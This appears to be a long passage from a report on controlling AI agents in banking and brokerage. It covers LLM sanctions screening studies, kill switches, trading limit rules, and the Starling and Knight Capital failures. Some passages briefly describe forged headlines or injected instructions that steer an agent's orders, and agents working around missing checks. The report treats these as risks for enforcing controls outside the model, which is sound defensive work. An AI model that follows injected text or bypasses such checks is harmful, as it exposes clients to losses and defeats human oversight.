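In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield tested the matching on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses, many of them deliberately difficult. Compared with the best fuzzy method, the larger models cut false positives by 92% and found 11% more true matches, but were more than 10,000 times slower. When the researchers sent only the uncertain cases to the models, the running time fell by 45% with no loss of accuracy. They think payments will need such a tiered system, while account opening can use the models more freely. Their test contained no personal names, so it does not show how the models would handle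 a name such as Abdurrahman.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested personal names using 7,103 entries from the UK and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found every listed person who applied under an exact name or a listed alias, but only 69% of those who used Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. A second search with embeddings, which turn names into numbers so that similar names lie close together, raised this to 74%, leaving 26% who would never reach an analyst of any kind.

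Huyut then gave the alerts to three language models that a bank could run on its own computers. Under the written policy, they could clear an alert only if the date of birth or the name clearly belonged to someone else. A small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, was not enough. For every 1,000 customers screened, the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that cleared alerts only when the dates of birth conflicted. They also wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people who had set off an alert.

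Huyut found that 21 of the invented customers had wrongly constructed birth dates. Without them, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%. With them included, the models had seemed about as safe as the rule.

The models made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek's model mostly erred by treating small date differences as conflicts, against the policy. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen's model found the name and date compatible with the list entry but cleared the alert anyway. Software can catch that contradiction by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision. Huyut suggests leaving dates to ordinary software and letting the model judge only the names, but did not test this. Larger models, or these three with reasoning switched on, might also do better.

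From July 2027, an EU regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept or refuse a customer. When an agent clears alerts, people no longer make the decisions in which someone on a sanctions list could be missed. Huyut therefore recommends that staff review a sample of the cleared alerts, rather than of the alerts the model passed on to them.

### False passes and false alarms

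A false pass is a check that approves something it should have stopped. A false alarm is a flag on something harmless. Because few applicants deserve refusal, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and the firm should refuse 0.5% of them. The check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

| | Should be refused | Should be accepted | Total |
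|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
| Passed | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 19% of the flags are correct. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases will find that most flags were false, and it may start to clear them too easily. The 25 false passes are harder to study because they are hidden among the approvals, about one in every 3,900.

The same check can look far better in a benchmark. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public test of matching on sanctions data from 45 jurisdictions, uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true matches found. The paper argues that a rise from 91% to 99% would mean materially fewer missed names and far less time spent on false alarms. But F1 depends on the share of test cases that are true matches. The check in the table scores 96% if half the cases are true matches,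 but 32% on the 100,000 applicants. A firm therefore needs both error rates from its vendor and has to apply them to its own mix of customers.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much staff work an agent could save by reviewing the flags. If the agent made errors at the same rate as Qwen's model in Huyut's test, it would send staff about 103 of the 1,990 harmless applicants and wrongly clear about 10 of the 475 others. Staff would read about 570 cases instead of 2,465, but false passes would rise from 25 to 35.

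Attackers can also change these figures. If better forgeries cut the catch rate to 70% and encouraged enough fraud to raise the share of bad applicants to 2%, 600 bad applicants would get through.

### Credit files, bank valuations and agents' credentials

For a credit check, the agent sends the applicant's details, the bureau looks for the matching file, and the lender receives the file or a score. American scores commonly run from 300 to 850. A lender might approve scores of 680 or more and refer those from 620 to 679 to a person. The bureau can return the wrong file, such as a father's for a son with the same name, or miscalculate a score, as Equifax did for many American consumers in 2022. "No file found" differs from a low score because it often means the applicant is young or new to the country. The lender's software should refer applicants without a file to a person or ask them for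 other evidence, such as bank statements.

Banks also check prices after a trade. In independent price verification, staff outside the trading desk compare traders' valuations of their positions with outside prices. International capital standards for banks call for this at least monthly. Suppose a trader values $10 million of a rarely traded bond at 98% of face value, a pricing service reports 96.5%, and the bank tolerates a difference of one percentage point. The staff ask the trader for evidence and, if it is weak, reduce the recorded value by $150,000.

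An outside price is a useful check only if it is independent. Some pricing services average the valuations that banks submit, so when few banks contribute prices for a bond, the trader's own figure may make up much of the average. Likewise, if one agent values a position and another verifies it, the two should not use the same price feed.

A different check applies when a customer's own agent contacts the broker. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to establish what the customer has allowed such an agent to do. One way is to have the customer log in and approve a signed digital token that specifies the agent, the permitted actions, a spending limit and an expiry time. At each request, the broker's software checks that the signature is valid, the token has not expired, the customer has not withdrawn permission, and the request is within the limits. A token for purchases of up to $500 a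 day would not authorize a $2,000 withdrawal.

A thief can use a stolen token unless the broker also requires proof that the sender holds a secret key that only the genuine agent has. Even with that proof, the token shows only that the customer authorized the agent. The agent may still place a trade the customer would not want, for example because it read a false headline.

### Failures that look like a clean result

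Some faults, such as an outdated sanctions list, produce an ordinary "no match" instead of an error message. On 28 January 2026 the UK closed one of its two sanctions lists, the Consolidated List of the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). The list remains available for reference but is no longer updated, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*. A system that still uses it has a valid file but misses everyone the government has listed since. OFSI's old search page carries a warning, but a program that reads only the search results would skip it.

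New entries also lack the OFSI Group ID that some systems relied on to distinguish entries, so a program that requires one may drop them. The government advised firms that buy screening from a vendor to ask how the change affects their data. The broker needs the date of the newest entry in the vendor's data, which it can compare with the government's current list. The date of the vendor's last download would not show whether the data is out of date, because the vendor may have recently downloaded the closed list.

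A vendor can also change its threshold. If it raises the threshold from 85 to 90 to reduce false alerts, a name that scores 87 changes from an alert to "no match", and the answer does not show why. The broker can ask for the score and apply its own threshold, but this does not help if the vendor changes how it calculates the score. A better protection is to submit the names of a few listed people every day, in several spellings, and raise an alarm if an expected alert does not come back.

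A correct result can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Suppose a vendor clears a customer at 9:00, the government adds the customer to its sanctions list at noon, and the agent releases a withdrawal at 15:00 because its notes still show the 9:00 result. The software that releases the money should repeat the check at that moment or reject any result older than a set limit.

A person's date of birth never changes, but a company can change owners without telling its bank. According to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, US institutions no longer have to verify a company's owners every time it opens another account, but they must do so if they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information. An agent that reuses an earlier ownership check therefore has to receive such facts, even if another department learned them.

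### The Starling Bank case

Starling, a British app-based bank, ran a faulty sanctions check from 20 July 2017 until it found the fault on 30 January 2023. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a configuration error meant that the bank screened individual customers only against people on the Consolidated List with UK citizenship or residency, who made up 39 of the 3,088 listed names (1.3%). At least one listed person had opened an account.

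The screening system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022, but the bank kept no figures on alert volumes that would have shown this. When it screened its 3.5 million customers again with the corrected settings, it received about 48,000 alerts, or about 14 per 1,000 customers. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 new customers producing no alerts would be roughly one in a million. With an alarm for unusually few alerts, the bank would probably have found the fault much sooner.

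Starling also screened customers only after it had opened their accounts, and then once every 14 days. A customer added to the sanctions list could keep using the account for up to two weeks, or one week on average. The bank had no record of testing the screening system's settings. It later moved to daily screening and hired outside testers.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, after a £12 million reduction for settling. The fine also covered Starling's breach of a 2021 agreement to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. Starling opened 54,359 such accounts after making the agreement. The case did not involve an AI agent, but an agent that called the same system would have received "no match" for the other 3,049 names.

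### When a service gives no answer

A firm has to decide in advance what happens when a required check returns no result. Its software can stop the action (fail closed) or carry on without the check (fail open).

Sanctions screening at Payoneer, a New York payments company, in effect failed open during backlogs. The US sanctions authority found that Payoneer's system automatically released payments that its filter had flagged, without any review (OFAC, 2021). This was one of several weaknesses behind 2,220 apparent sanctions violations, worth about $794,000, between 2013 and 2018. Payoneer paid about $1.39 million to settle and now holds flagged payments during a backlog.

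Failing closed also causes problems. If staff can review 60 flags an hour and 50 new ones arrive each hour, a backlog of 200 takes 20 hours to clear. Meanwhile, honest customers cannot pay their rent, and managers come under pressure to release everything at once. But failing open removes the protection entirely. In the earlier example, the check cuts bad accounts from 500 to 25, so without it a firm would let in bad applicants at 20 times the usual rate. Criminals who learned of the outage might also rush to apply.

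Whether an agent should proceed without an unavailable check (fail open) or stop (fail closed) should depend mainly on whether the firm can undo the action. The example broker could open an account during an outage and keep it frozen until the identity check is complete, which the US rule allows. It could not recall money sent to a sanctioned person, so withdrawals should fail closed. Failing open makes sense when the missing check is only a second safeguard and delay would do more harm. For example, if a backup price source is down, a client should still be able to sell part of a risky position at a price that has passed the other tests.

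An agent may work around a missing check or price, so the firm should build its choice to fail open or closed into the software that carries out the action. This software also has to distinguish "no match" from "no answer". If it treats an empty reply as zero matches, it fails open even when the firm has chosen to fail closed.

### Relying on another party's check

A firm usually remains responsible for a check that another company carried out. American rules make one real exception, which lets a broker rely on another financial institution to identify a customer they share. The reliance must be reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must be supervised by a federal regulator and subject to anti-money-laundering rules, and it must certify every year, under a contract, that it is doing the work. If these conditions are met, the broker is not responsible for the other institution's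 failures.

A broker may hire a verification service that is not a regulated financial institution, but the broker "remains solely responsible" for compliance and must actively monitor how well the checks work, according to the release on govinfo.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lets countries permit financial institutions to rely on third parties for customer checks. Under its Recommendation 17, "ultimate responsibility" stays with the institution that relies on the check, which must also obtain the necessary customer information immediately. CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, publishes the text as *Recommendation 17*.

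The UK's *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017* follow the FATF approach. A firm may rely on another supervised firm for customer checks or outsource them to a vendor, but it remains liable for any failure. If it relies on another supervised firm, it must obtain the customer's information at once and arrange to receive copies of the documents on request.

These rules cover customer identification and do not excuse a breach of sanctions. A British bank that pays a sanctioned person cannot defend itself by showing that another bank correctly verified the person's identity.

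The main argument for leaving responsibility with the firm is that the firm chooses the vendor, sets the threshold and decides what its agent does with the result. If liability passed to the vendor, firms would have less reason to avoid the cheapest and most lenient vendor. But a firm cannot inspect a vendor's matching software and may be held responsible for an error it had no way to find. The American exception applies only where a federal regulator supervises the other party, which is a sensible limit. The example broker's vendor is not a financial institution, so the broker would have to answer to its supervisor for the vendor's false passes, even if the contract let it recover some of the cost.

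## Limits and stops that work without the agent

A broker can write "never place an order above $25,000" into its agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of each cycle. The agent will probably comply most of the time, but the model also reads headlines, tool results and its own old notes, and any of these can outweigh the instruction. If the order function accepts whatever the agent sends, a forged headline or an arithmetic error can still produce an order for $60,000.

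The refusal therefore has to come from software that the agent can neither change nor bypass. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a design in which the model may suggest any action but cannot authorize one. A separate program decides using fixed rules, and only the software behind that program holds the passwords and keys for the exchange. The paper separates the two because a component cannot reliably enforce limits that it can also bypass. For the same reason, even a checking program written in conventional code gives little protection if the agent can reach the exchange by another route.

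### One order from proposal to release

Suppose the example broker's agent wants to buy 400 shares for a client with a $150,000 portfolio. It fills in a fixed form with the account, the share, the quantity, a limit price of $50.20 and the exchange. The order is worth $20,080. The checking software then applies the broker's rules, and one failure is enough to refuse the order:

| Check | What the software compares | This order |
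|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's credential with a register of active agents and their tasks | Registered for rebalancing |
| Mandate | The share and the account with what the client has allowed, and until when | Listed shares allowed, mandate still in force |
| Price | The limit price with a reference price that the software fetches itself | 0.4% above $50.00, against a maximum of 5% |
| Size | The order's value with a cap, and the order with other recent ones | Under the $25,000 cap, no duplicate |
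| Exposure | The client's total position in the share with a limit | $37,080, against a limit of $37,500 |
| Approval | The order's value with the level at which a person must agree | Above $15,000, so a member of staff approves it |

The exposure check has to count orders that the exchange has not yet filled:

holding + open buy orders + new order ≤ limit

Here the client holds $12,000 of the share and has $5,000 in open orders, so the new order brings the total to just within the limit. If the software left out open orders, the agent could send ten such orders within a second. Each would pass because it would appear to bring the holding to only $32,080, and the client could end up with more than $200,000 of one share in a $150,000 portfolio.

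If an order passes every check, the software in Gong and colleagues' design issues a signed token for that order alone. The token contains a short code calculated from every field of the order, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The program that sends orders to the exchange recalculates the code before releasing an order. If the agent has changed 400 shares to 4,000 since the token was issued, the codes differ and the program refuses the order. It also refuses a second order that uses the same token. If the software cannot establish the client's mandate or current position, it blocks the order.

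The checking software gives each refusal a reason code, such as "exposure limit", based on its own rules. The agent may attach an explanation to its proposal, but the explanation does not affect the result. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a similar design that also separates evidence from permission. For example, a record showing that the client has enough money for a purchase does not authorize the purchase. Permission can also lapse when the order's text is unchanged, because the portfolio or the firm's policy has changed since the check.

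### A test of the separated design

Gong and colleagues wrote 48 test cases, 12 in each of four areas: corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Eight were valid actions and 36 were unauthorized ones, such as an excessive amount, an expired mandate or a payment with a substituted recipient. In the other four, the payment went through but the seller did not deliver the service. The researchers ran every case through three designs:

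| Design | Unauthorized actions accepted | Valid actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| "Prompt policy" | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate authorization | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

No language model took part in the test, so the figure of 20 does not measure how often a model breaks the rules in its prompt. The "prompt policy" design was ordinary code that checked each action in the same software layer that runs the agent, then passed it on without a token. It stopped excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It let through outdated policies, injected instructions, substituted recipients, substituted payment routes and repeated use of one permission. Each of those five attacks appeared once in each area, which accounts for all 20.

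Most of these failures come from the gap between the check and the action, which the token closes. The code approved a payment to one recipient, something changed the recipient, and the payment went out without another check.

Gong and colleagues claim only that the mechanism works, because the results follow largely from how they built the designs. A design with no checks accepts everything, and a design with a compulsory check for each listed attack accepts none of those attacks. They wrote the attacks, the defences and the comparison designs. They did not test stolen keys, a compromised checking program or many actions arriving at once. Eight valid cases are too few to show how often the separated design would block legitimate business. The test supports checking the exact order at the last step, but it does not estimate how many bad orders a bank would avoid by doing so.

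### What American and European rules require

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. If the example broker sends its orders through another broker, the rule applies to that broker instead. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires controls that reject an order if it would exceed a credit or capital threshold preset for the customer or for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may reach the trading system, and surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

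SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them. If any electronic system helps to execute an order, the controls before the trade must be automatic. A broker whose staff approve each of an agent's orders by hand would therefore still need software limits. The broker sets the dollar amounts and must be able to show why it chose them.

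Many firms set up or manage their trading limits poorly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examination findings, describes brokers that set unreasonable thresholds, exempted certain order types from price checks, or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA recommends testing whether the controls block orders that exceed a limit, and making sure that temporarily raised limits return to their original level.

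The EU's rules for algorithmic traders, known as RTS 6, are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm, before it uses an algorithm, to set limits on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions held and the number of trading venues. Each order must then pass price collars and caps on value and volume, and the firm must also cap the number of messages it sends. As in the exposure check above, every order must count toward the limits as soon as the firm sends it. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

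Under RTS 6, a firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorize it. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. To do this, it must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order.

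Most of these duties apply unchanged to a language-model agent. Under the EU definition, quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders. An agent that chooses the quantity or the price meets this definition, whatever kind of program it is. Caps, collars, duplicate checks and kill functionality apply to the order, so they work the same way however the agent reached its decision.

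A firm must also test that its algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", and a person designated by senior management must authorize each substantial update. These duties are harder to meet with an agent whose decisions vary and whose model another company can update, so the firm needs a contract that fixes the model version or at least requires notice of updates. Checks for duplicate orders also need some adjustment, because a faulty conventional program tends to repeat an identical order, whereas an agent that has lost track of its first order may send one for 400 shares and then one for 395.

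Both rules concern trading. Neither limits how many accounts the example broker's agent may open in an hour or how much money it may release, so the broker has to set those caps itself.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It had limits that day, but the relevant ones could not block an order. No AI was involved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

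Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once used a count of the shares it had bought to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on.

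When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders to the market long after those 212 had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it did not own the shares it sold. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute, and later paid a $12 million penalty.

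Several ordinary controls could have stopped this much sooner:

- Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.
- The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the sending of orders.
- Knight had no capital threshold for the whole firm that could block orders, and the position limits of its trading groups ignored open orders.
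- A cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212.
- The main risk monitor depended on people watching it. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect, and they looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

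For a firm that uses agents, the location of the failed control matters most. A broker could check every proposal from its agent perfectly and still suffer a loss like Knight's if the program that sends the orders were faulty. The last check has to happen immediately before orders reach the exchange and compare them with what the firm authorized.

### How to stop an agent

A kill switch immediately halts an agent and cancels its open orders. It has to act on the software that sends orders and payments, because a message telling the model to stop would be just another instruction in its prompt and would depend on the model following it.

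Software should stop the agent automatically when something measurable goes wrong quickly, for instance when orders per minute reach five times the usual number, losses pass a daily limit, or the checking software suddenly rejects far more proposals than normal. RTS 6 requires an alert within five seconds of a problem, and in five seconds the example broker's agent makes five or six more decisions. If a person then takes five minutes to read the alert and react, the agent makes another 333. People are better placed to judge slower signs, such as a run of odd complaints from customers.

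Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argues in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* for graduated controls. The bank would first slow the agent, then restrict it, then require human approval, and only then stop it, because an abrupt stop in the middle of payments or fraud checks causes its own incident. This is good advice when an agent's decisions are gradually getting worse, but a sudden burst of orders should lead straight to a full stop, because in a case like Knight's each minute spent on an intermediate step would have cost millions.

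An agent should be easier to stop than to restart. Stopping a rebalancing agent by mistake costs its clients little, so any trained person on duty should be able to stop it without first asking the desk that profits from it. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor trading, and compliance staff must always be able to contact whoever has access to the kill function. The agent may be allowed to stop itself, but only a designated person who knows what went wrong should be able to restart it.

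The order of the steps matters as well:

1. Block new orders and payments.
2. Cancel every unused token.
3. Cancel the agent's open orders.
4. Ask the exchange which orders it cancelled and which it had already filled.

If the software cancelled open orders first, the agent might notice they were gone and send them again. Unused tokens pose a similar danger. If each token lasts 30 seconds and every decision produces one, about 33 could still be valid when someone presses the switch. Gong and colleagues list tokens already in circulation among the things a firm must govern, but they did not test how fast a cancellation takes effect in their prototype.

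The broker also needs a way to cancel orders when its own systems have failed. According to the rules published by Better Regulation, EU trading venues must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request. The broker should therefore keep the venue's emergency number outside the systems that may be down.

Cancelling orders does not undo what the agent has already done. If it has sold $20,000 of one company's shares for a client and is stopped before buying another's, the client is left holding cash and misses any rise in the market. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading. In practice, the software should record the stage each action has reached, so that staff can decide whether to complete or reverse it.

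Payments need particular care because the broker may have sent an instruction without receiving confirmation. Staff should ask the bank what happened before trying again, and reuse the original reference number for any second attempt so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. The stop should leave in place any orders that clients placed themselves. One may be a stop-loss order, which sells a share automatically if it falls to a set price, and cancelling it would remove the client's protection.

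Firms need to practise using these controls. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch the bank has not tested in production "isn't a control". RTS 6 requires firms to test their shutdown and continuity arrangements every year. For an agent that handles thousands of decisions an hour, a short monthly stop at a quiet time would be more convincing than an annual test.

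### How prepared banks say they are

The most widely quoted figure on kill switches comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). The company, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. One question asked which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 37.83% and kill-switch protocols by 34.35%, a combined 72%. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

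Later accounts turned this into a stronger claim. Wolters Kluwer (2026) stated in its press release that 34.35% of respondents reported kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then ran a headline saying that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting.

About 79 respondents considered kill switches their bank's weakest area, which is a reason for concern, but the survey does not show how many banks could stop an agent today. It did not ask whether a bank had a kill switch. A respondent whose bank has a good one could still have named it as the weakest of four strong areas, and one whose bank has none could have chosen regulatory reporting instead. Several respondents may also work for the same bank.

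### Orders that pass every check

Suppose a forged headline led the agent to propose the order for 400 shares in the earlier example. The agent is registered, the client allows such shares, the price is close to the market, and the size and exposure are within their limits, so the checking software follows its rules and releases the order. It also releases a withdrawal to a sanctioned person if the verification service has wrongly returned "clear".

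In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight used test data for a weekend exercise, and on Monday morning one of its desks mistakenly kept using that data to generate price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Knight fixed the system involved but did not examine whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other causes.

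False data can also make the limits ineffective. If the price check takes its reference from the same feed as the agent, and the feed shows $10 for a share worth $50, an order to sell at $10 passes the check. The check would also reject an order at the true price. The checking software therefore needs its own source, or at least a fallback. FINRA recommends choosing reference data so that a firm can substitute another figure, such as the previous day's closing price, when one is missing. The software still has to compare sources to catch a price that is present but false.

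One response is to check evidence about the data when authorizing an action. In Gong and colleagues' design, the checking software also receives a record of the inputs' quality and can refuse a proposal that rests on an old price or an unconfirmed headline. This is worth doing because it makes the data tests compulsory, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that an item can still be false even if a trusted party has vouched for it.

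Tighter limits reduce the damage from false data even if no one detects it, but per-client limits do little when the same headline affects many accounts. An agent that bought $2,000 of the same share for each of 5,000 clients would spend $10 million with no order near the $25,000 cap or the threshold for human approval.

Rule 15c3-5 calls for finer thresholds by sector or security "where appropriate", and they seem appropriate for an agent that manages thousands of accounts. With a cap of $1 million an hour on net purchases of any one company's shares across all clients, the example broker would have stopped after 500 accounts. The cap would sometimes delay a legitimate rebalancing, but these clients can wait an hour.

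## The people who approve, review and answer for decisions

An order can pass every automatic check and still be wrong because it relies on a forged headline or a wrong "clear" result from a third-party check. Firms rely on people to catch some of these errors. The firm is legally accountable for the errors that people don't catch, and in Britain a named manager sometimes is too.

### Supervision as a legal duty

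The main American rule for brokers is FINRA's *3110. Supervision*. A broker must run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and put its procedures in writing. It must also appoint a registered principal (a manager qualified to supervise) for each type of business, but the firm keeps final responsibility for supervision. A principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. Supervisors may not supervise their own work or have their pay set by people they supervise.

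A principal at the example broker does not have to read all 32,000 decisions a day. The rule lets a firm use a "risk-based review system" if the system provides enough information to focus on the areas with the most numerous and most serious risks of violation. The broker must be able to justify how it chooses what to read. For staff correspondence, FINRA says that merely opening a message is not sufficient review. A similar standard would suit the approval of an agent's orders, where merely clicking "approve" would not count as sufficient review.

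Rule 3120 requires firms to test whether their written procedures are reasonably designed, according to CertFuel's *Broker-Dealer Supervision*, a guide for exam candidates. Rules 3110 and 3120 took effect in December 2014, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) announced, long before brokers had agents. Rule 3110 covers the activities of each "associated person", a term that does not include software. The law firm Snell & Wilmer nevertheless reads FINRA as requiring the same controls for automated workflows as for an associated person doing a comparable job, in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*. FINRA's *GenAI* uses milder wording, listing human review of outputs and regular checks for errors among the things firms may want to consider.

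The broker can avoid most of this dispute by naming a principal for each agent, which makes it clear who must act when something looks wrong. Rule 3110 already requires a principal for the business the agent carries out.

The British regime puts more responsibility on individuals. Each senior manager at a bank or broker has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can act against the manager for not taking the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

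Firms told the FCA's Mills Review that they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when AI is involved, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). The FCA reports that none of the firms wanted to change the accountability regime itself. The Review accepts that opaque decisions, and models that become less accurate as conditions change, could make it harder to identify who was responsible.

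The Mills Review holds individuals accountable even where parts of a model's behaviour "sit outside their direct control", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. A manager who cannot control the model still decides whether to deploy it, what limits to set and how many people review its work, which is a reason to hold them accountable. The FCA's November 2026 expectations leave that responsibility in place.

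### Questions from bank examiners

American bank supervisors have no guidance specific to agents, but they have started asking about them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve have asked banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, customer identification and sanctions screening, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The article relies on three unnamed people, one of whom said that AI now comes up in every bank examination.

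Examiners asked whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorized limits, what human oversight the bank had, whether the bank could shut a system down, and who had the authority to intervene. A bank with a working kill switch may still lose several minutes if the night shift does not know whether it is allowed to shut the system down.

The examiners were gathering information, not restricting particular uses. In April the agencies also said they planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that the agencies should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future". By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers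 and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### Losses caused by a customer's own agent

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, changed its online-banking terms on 24 November 2026. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that customers who let an outside AI agent into their accounts are now responsible for what it does there, including its mistakes. Several other large banks tightened their terms around the same time while building their own AI assistants. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings to customers.

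California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who use AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) also describes regulators looking at banks' liability policies. Lawyers expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer-protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

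A bank is better placed than its customer to cap the payments of the customer's agent or notice that the agent is behaving strangely, even though the bank did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it. The customer usually cannot inspect it either. A term that puts every loss on the customer gives the bank less reason to set caps or watch for strange behavior. The Wells Fargo terms concern outside agents, so they do not settle who pays when a bank's own agent sends money to the wrong account.

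Uncertainty about liability also affects how much a firm lets an agent do. According to Freshfields' account of the Review, a firm that cannot establish who is responsible for a loss caused by an outside agent is likely to require a person to confirm each step.

### From Operator to Observer

The Mills Review describes five roles for the person working with an AI system. At the example broker, they would change the job of rebalancing portfolios as follows:

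| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Asks the AI which portfolios have drifted from their targets, then plans and places the trades |
| Collaborator | Works out the trades together with the AI |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and guidance while the AI leads the planning |
| Approver | Authorizes orders that the AI has prepared |
| Observer | Sets limits in advance and monitors the results while the AI trades |

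An Operator who knows the client may notice a strange trade while planning it. An Approver sees the trade only after the planning is done, along with a plausible explanation, and has to work backwards to find the mistake. An Observer may never see the trade at all. The FCA therefore associates the early roles with risks of inaccuracy and over-reliance, and the Observer role with deeper problems of consent, accountability and redress.

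The Review does not expect every task to reach Observer. It favours more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse, and stronger human control over high-value ones. Slaughter and May note that, for the FCA's own supervisory work, the Review recommends going no further than Consultant and Approver, so human supervisors would keep the key decisions.

Approver and Observer cover several quite different working arrangements. Suppose that checking one decision takes two minutes and that 2% of the broker's actions exceed its $15,000 approval threshold:

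| Arrangement | Work at the example broker | Staff needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | 4,000 cases an hour | 134 | Delays every order and invites approval without reading |
| Approval above a threshold | 80 cases an hour | 3 | Misses many small actions that add up to a large one |
| Live monitoring | Watching totals, refusals and unusual patterns | 1 or 2 | Some actions go through before anyone reacts |
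| Later review | A sample of 299 cases a day | 2 | Finds errors only after the agent has acted |

The broker could cut the 134 approvers to 17 by allowing 15 seconds per case, but a person can do little more than read the order in that time. Approval before each action makes sense for an agent that proposes ten bond trades a day, but it would cost the example broker more than having staff rebalance the portfolios themselves with ordinary software.

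Threshold approval has a person review the decisions where a single mistake would cost the most. It would not have caught the 5,000 small purchases described earlier, but a monitor tracking total purchases by company could have detected them. The arrangements therefore work best together.

### How many decisions to review

Later review depends on sampling. If a share p of decisions is wrong and a reviewer reads n of them at random:

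chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

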